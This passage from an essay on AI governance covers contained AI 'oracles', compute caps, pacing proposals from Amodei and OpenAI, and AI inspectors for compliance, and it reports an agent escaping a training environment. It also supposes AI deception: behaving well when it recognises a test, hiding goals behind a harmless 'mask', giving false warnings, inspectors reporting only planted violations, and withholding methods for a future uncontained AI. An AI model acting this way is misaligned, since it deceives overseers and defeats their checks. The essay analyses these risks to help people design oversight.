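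The operators of a contained AI could stage something similar. They might build a copy of a company's network inside the box, give the AI a harmless task, and let outside scientists see whether it attacks the network to complete the task. This would be much safer than a real escape but easier to dismiss, since nobody would get hurt and critics could blame the test's setup. The AI might also recognise the test and behave well. A demonstration impressive enough to frighten a government would also show rivals what they could build.

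One forum writer has proposed looking inside the AI for evidence. Researchers would first learn how it represents facts by searching its internal workings for patterns that match well-known facts, such as simple ones about the sky, the sea and the land. They would then question the part that stores its beliefs directly, bypassing the part that talks to people. They might ask how many humans it expects to exist in 1,000 years if somebody gives it unmonitored internet access tomorrow. If the answer was close to zero, they would take it to world leaders.

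The method only has to produce a clear confession some of the time, and an AI predicting its own crimes is more alarming than a scientist predicting them. But a low number could have an innocent explanation, such as people choosing to change their bodies so much that the question no longer counts them as human. A high number would prove even less. The writer worried that an AI expecting the inspection could build a large, harmless-looking "mask" for researchers to examine and keep its real goals in a small hidden part.

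### Why officials may ignore a warning

A contained AI could also just warn people that disaster is coming. How much the warning should change their minds depends on how likely the AI would be to give it if there were no danger.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a certain project will end in disaster. An honest oracle would warn them in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. After a warning from such an oracle, they should put the chance at

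$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Now suppose they think the oracle is equally likely to be honest or to want the project closed, in which case it would warn them whether or not the warning was true. The same warning should then raise their estimate only to about 16%. An unfriendly AI could easily have such a motive, because a rival project might build an AI with different goals. Greater capability doesn't help, because a more capable system's lies are harder to detect.

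Accurate forecasts on ordinary questions would show that the oracle was competent, but not that it was honest, since a patient hostile system would make them too.

Officials may also distrust the people who deliver the warning. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the industry's warnings were "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". The following month, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that Washington was losing patience with AI's leaders, who were becoming a political liability. These executives were warning about their own products. Operators who asked a government to shut down their competitors, based on the output of a machine that only they could question, would probably face more suspicion.

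Experiments that other laboratories can repeat with their own models would avoid both problems, because officials could then ignore where the idea came from.

### Tools without autonomous general AI

People could also restrain dangerous AI without waiting for an oracle. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build "Tool AI", Aguirre's term for systems that lack part of this combination, such as a narrow program that designs proteins or a general assistant that needs constant human oversight.

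An oracle able to plan how to stop rival projects would be both general and intelligent, so it would be permitted only because it lacked autonomy. A short program that turns a language model into an agent could give it that autonomy in an afternoon. Aguirre adds that developers should have to make a tool more controllable as it becomes more capable. Operators who suspect that their system is hostile would struggle to meet that condition.

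Aguirre recommends four measures:

- Developers would measure and report all the computing they use to train and run AI, and inspectors would have technical means to verify the figures.
- Governments would set hard caps on computing for both training and operation. The second cap matters because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person gets through a year's thinking in less than four days.
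- A developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had been careful. Safer designs would be exempt. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, an insurer would want at least $1 billion a year to cover it, so companies would have a strong reason to build tools.
- Rules would get stricter as systems became more dangerous, and the most capable would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone could develop them.

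Enforcement would rely on the few companies that make specialised AI chips, and the chips could have security features that enforce the caps. This is far more practical than inspecting every programmer. But regulators would have to keep lowering the caps as better methods reduced the computing power that a dangerous AI needs.

Aguirre thinks political will is the main thing missing. If it comes in time, he expects it to come from people realising what AI developers are doing. A good demonstration could therefore help his plan. He also thinks well-designed tools can help people govern powerful AI.

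### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the escape, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that became necessary.

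This is a modest request, since nobody has to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork in advance, because otherwise, when they need to coordinate, they will be unable to or will have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. But having the tools doesn't establish when that point has come, and each company could keep thinking it was still in the future.

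### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies could no longer deal with the risks just by spending more on safety, and now had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He suggested that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that America seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

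His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, not only when they sold it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as its employees, as bank supervisors do. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could block the training of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

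Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train. Amodei had considered a limit on computing, like Aguirre's, but now prefers limits based on what a model can do, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Such limits are harder to verify, since inspectors have to judge a model's abilities rather than count chips.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei called the 14-day wait a first step that might be extended, and Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

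A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, a 60-day wait loses only 20 days, since researchers still do work that would have taken them 40 days with the new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total delay using a detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait for each new system postpones superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The figures depend on the model's assumptions about future progress, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

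Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier said that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the lower speed from 50 to 85.

Lifland also wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

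Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. By Amodei's account, American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, so America acting alone can't safely delay by more than that. That may be enough if the remaining problems mostly need careful engineering. If they take many years to solve, as Lifland believes, a slowdown in one country will be too short. Nobody knows how long the work will take, which is a good reason to start negotiating now.

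Other critics object that the calls for limits come from AI companies themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has also brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use the rules to protect themselves. His competitors could face the same suspicion, since VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day.

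Amodei's proposal does include terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for. It would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and it would hold companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both, though he finds even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

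### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. Laboratories would agree on shared limits, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

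The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the idea a week earlier, when Jakub Pachocki proposed it. If a text has $N$ words and the model gave the $i$th word a probability of $p_i$ before seeing it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

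A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a score that no laboratory could go below. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's scores, but explained why the measure would make a poor limit by itself. It describes a model after its first stage of training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and the limit would give it a reason to do so. A laboratory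 could also easily game the measure, for instance by testing its model on unusually difficult text to make it look weaker.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is sensible but demanding, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that monitoring is getting harder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

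OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes slow down alone, but a company that falls behind its competitors by pausing might not pause for long unless they had to slow down too.

### Checking that everyone complies

Each proposal needs a different kind of inspection, and a contained AI could help with some of them.

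| Proposal | What inspectors have to establish | Where a contained AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's computing caps | How much computing each developer uses | Comparing records of chips, electricity and training runs to find computing that a developer hasn't declared |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Whether the new tools for slowing AI would work | Looking for ways to cheat the tools before anyone relies on them |
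| Amodei's waiting period | Whether staff used a new model only for safety and security work | Reading through the model's tasks and picking out research on more capable AI |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards match | Searching for dangerous abilities that human testers have missed |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The model's perplexity, and whether people can still monitor it | Little help with the score, which a simple program can calculate; more with testing the monitors |

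Inspectors sometimes cannot show outsiders the evidence for their conclusions, a problem that containment might ease. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material from the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which a rival laboratory or a foreign government might not do.

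The on-site AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested could read the same material in a sealed room and give a one-word answer to a question both sides had agreed on. The operators would then erase the inspector so that it carried no secrets to its next inspection. An oracle's restrictions make it of little use for planning a pivotal act, but they are an advantage here because the company wants as little information as possible to leave the room.

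This would work better for some questions than for others. The question of whether anyone used a particular model for a forbidden task during a particular two-week period has a fairly definite answer, though some tasks could be hard to classify. A tool for finding errors in models, for example, could count as both safety work and capability research. METR's question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is less suitable. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a one-word answer would hide that uncertainty.

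Both sides would also have to trust the inspector. They could test it by planting fake violations in the records. If it caught all 100 they planted, they could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 3% of violations like those. But a hostile inspector might recognize the planted violations and report only those, and the company could still withhold the incriminating records.

America and China could each build an inspector and let both examine the same records, with either one able to raise an alarm. If each missed 5% of violations and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.25%. But there would be more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 5% of honest projects, nearly 10% would be flagged by at least one of them. The inspectors' mistakes might not be independent, especially if the two countries had trained their systems on much the same text.

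For most of this work, the inspector wouldn't need to be more capable than the AI it was inspecting. An older model that researchers had studied for years could read task records and compare electricity bills, and both governments would find it easier to trust. A more capable and less trusted system would be worth the extra risk only for jobs the older one couldn't do, such as finding a method, unknown to human inspectors, of hiding a training run. People could test any method it reported, but it might withhold the best one so that a future uncontained AI with goals like its own could use it.
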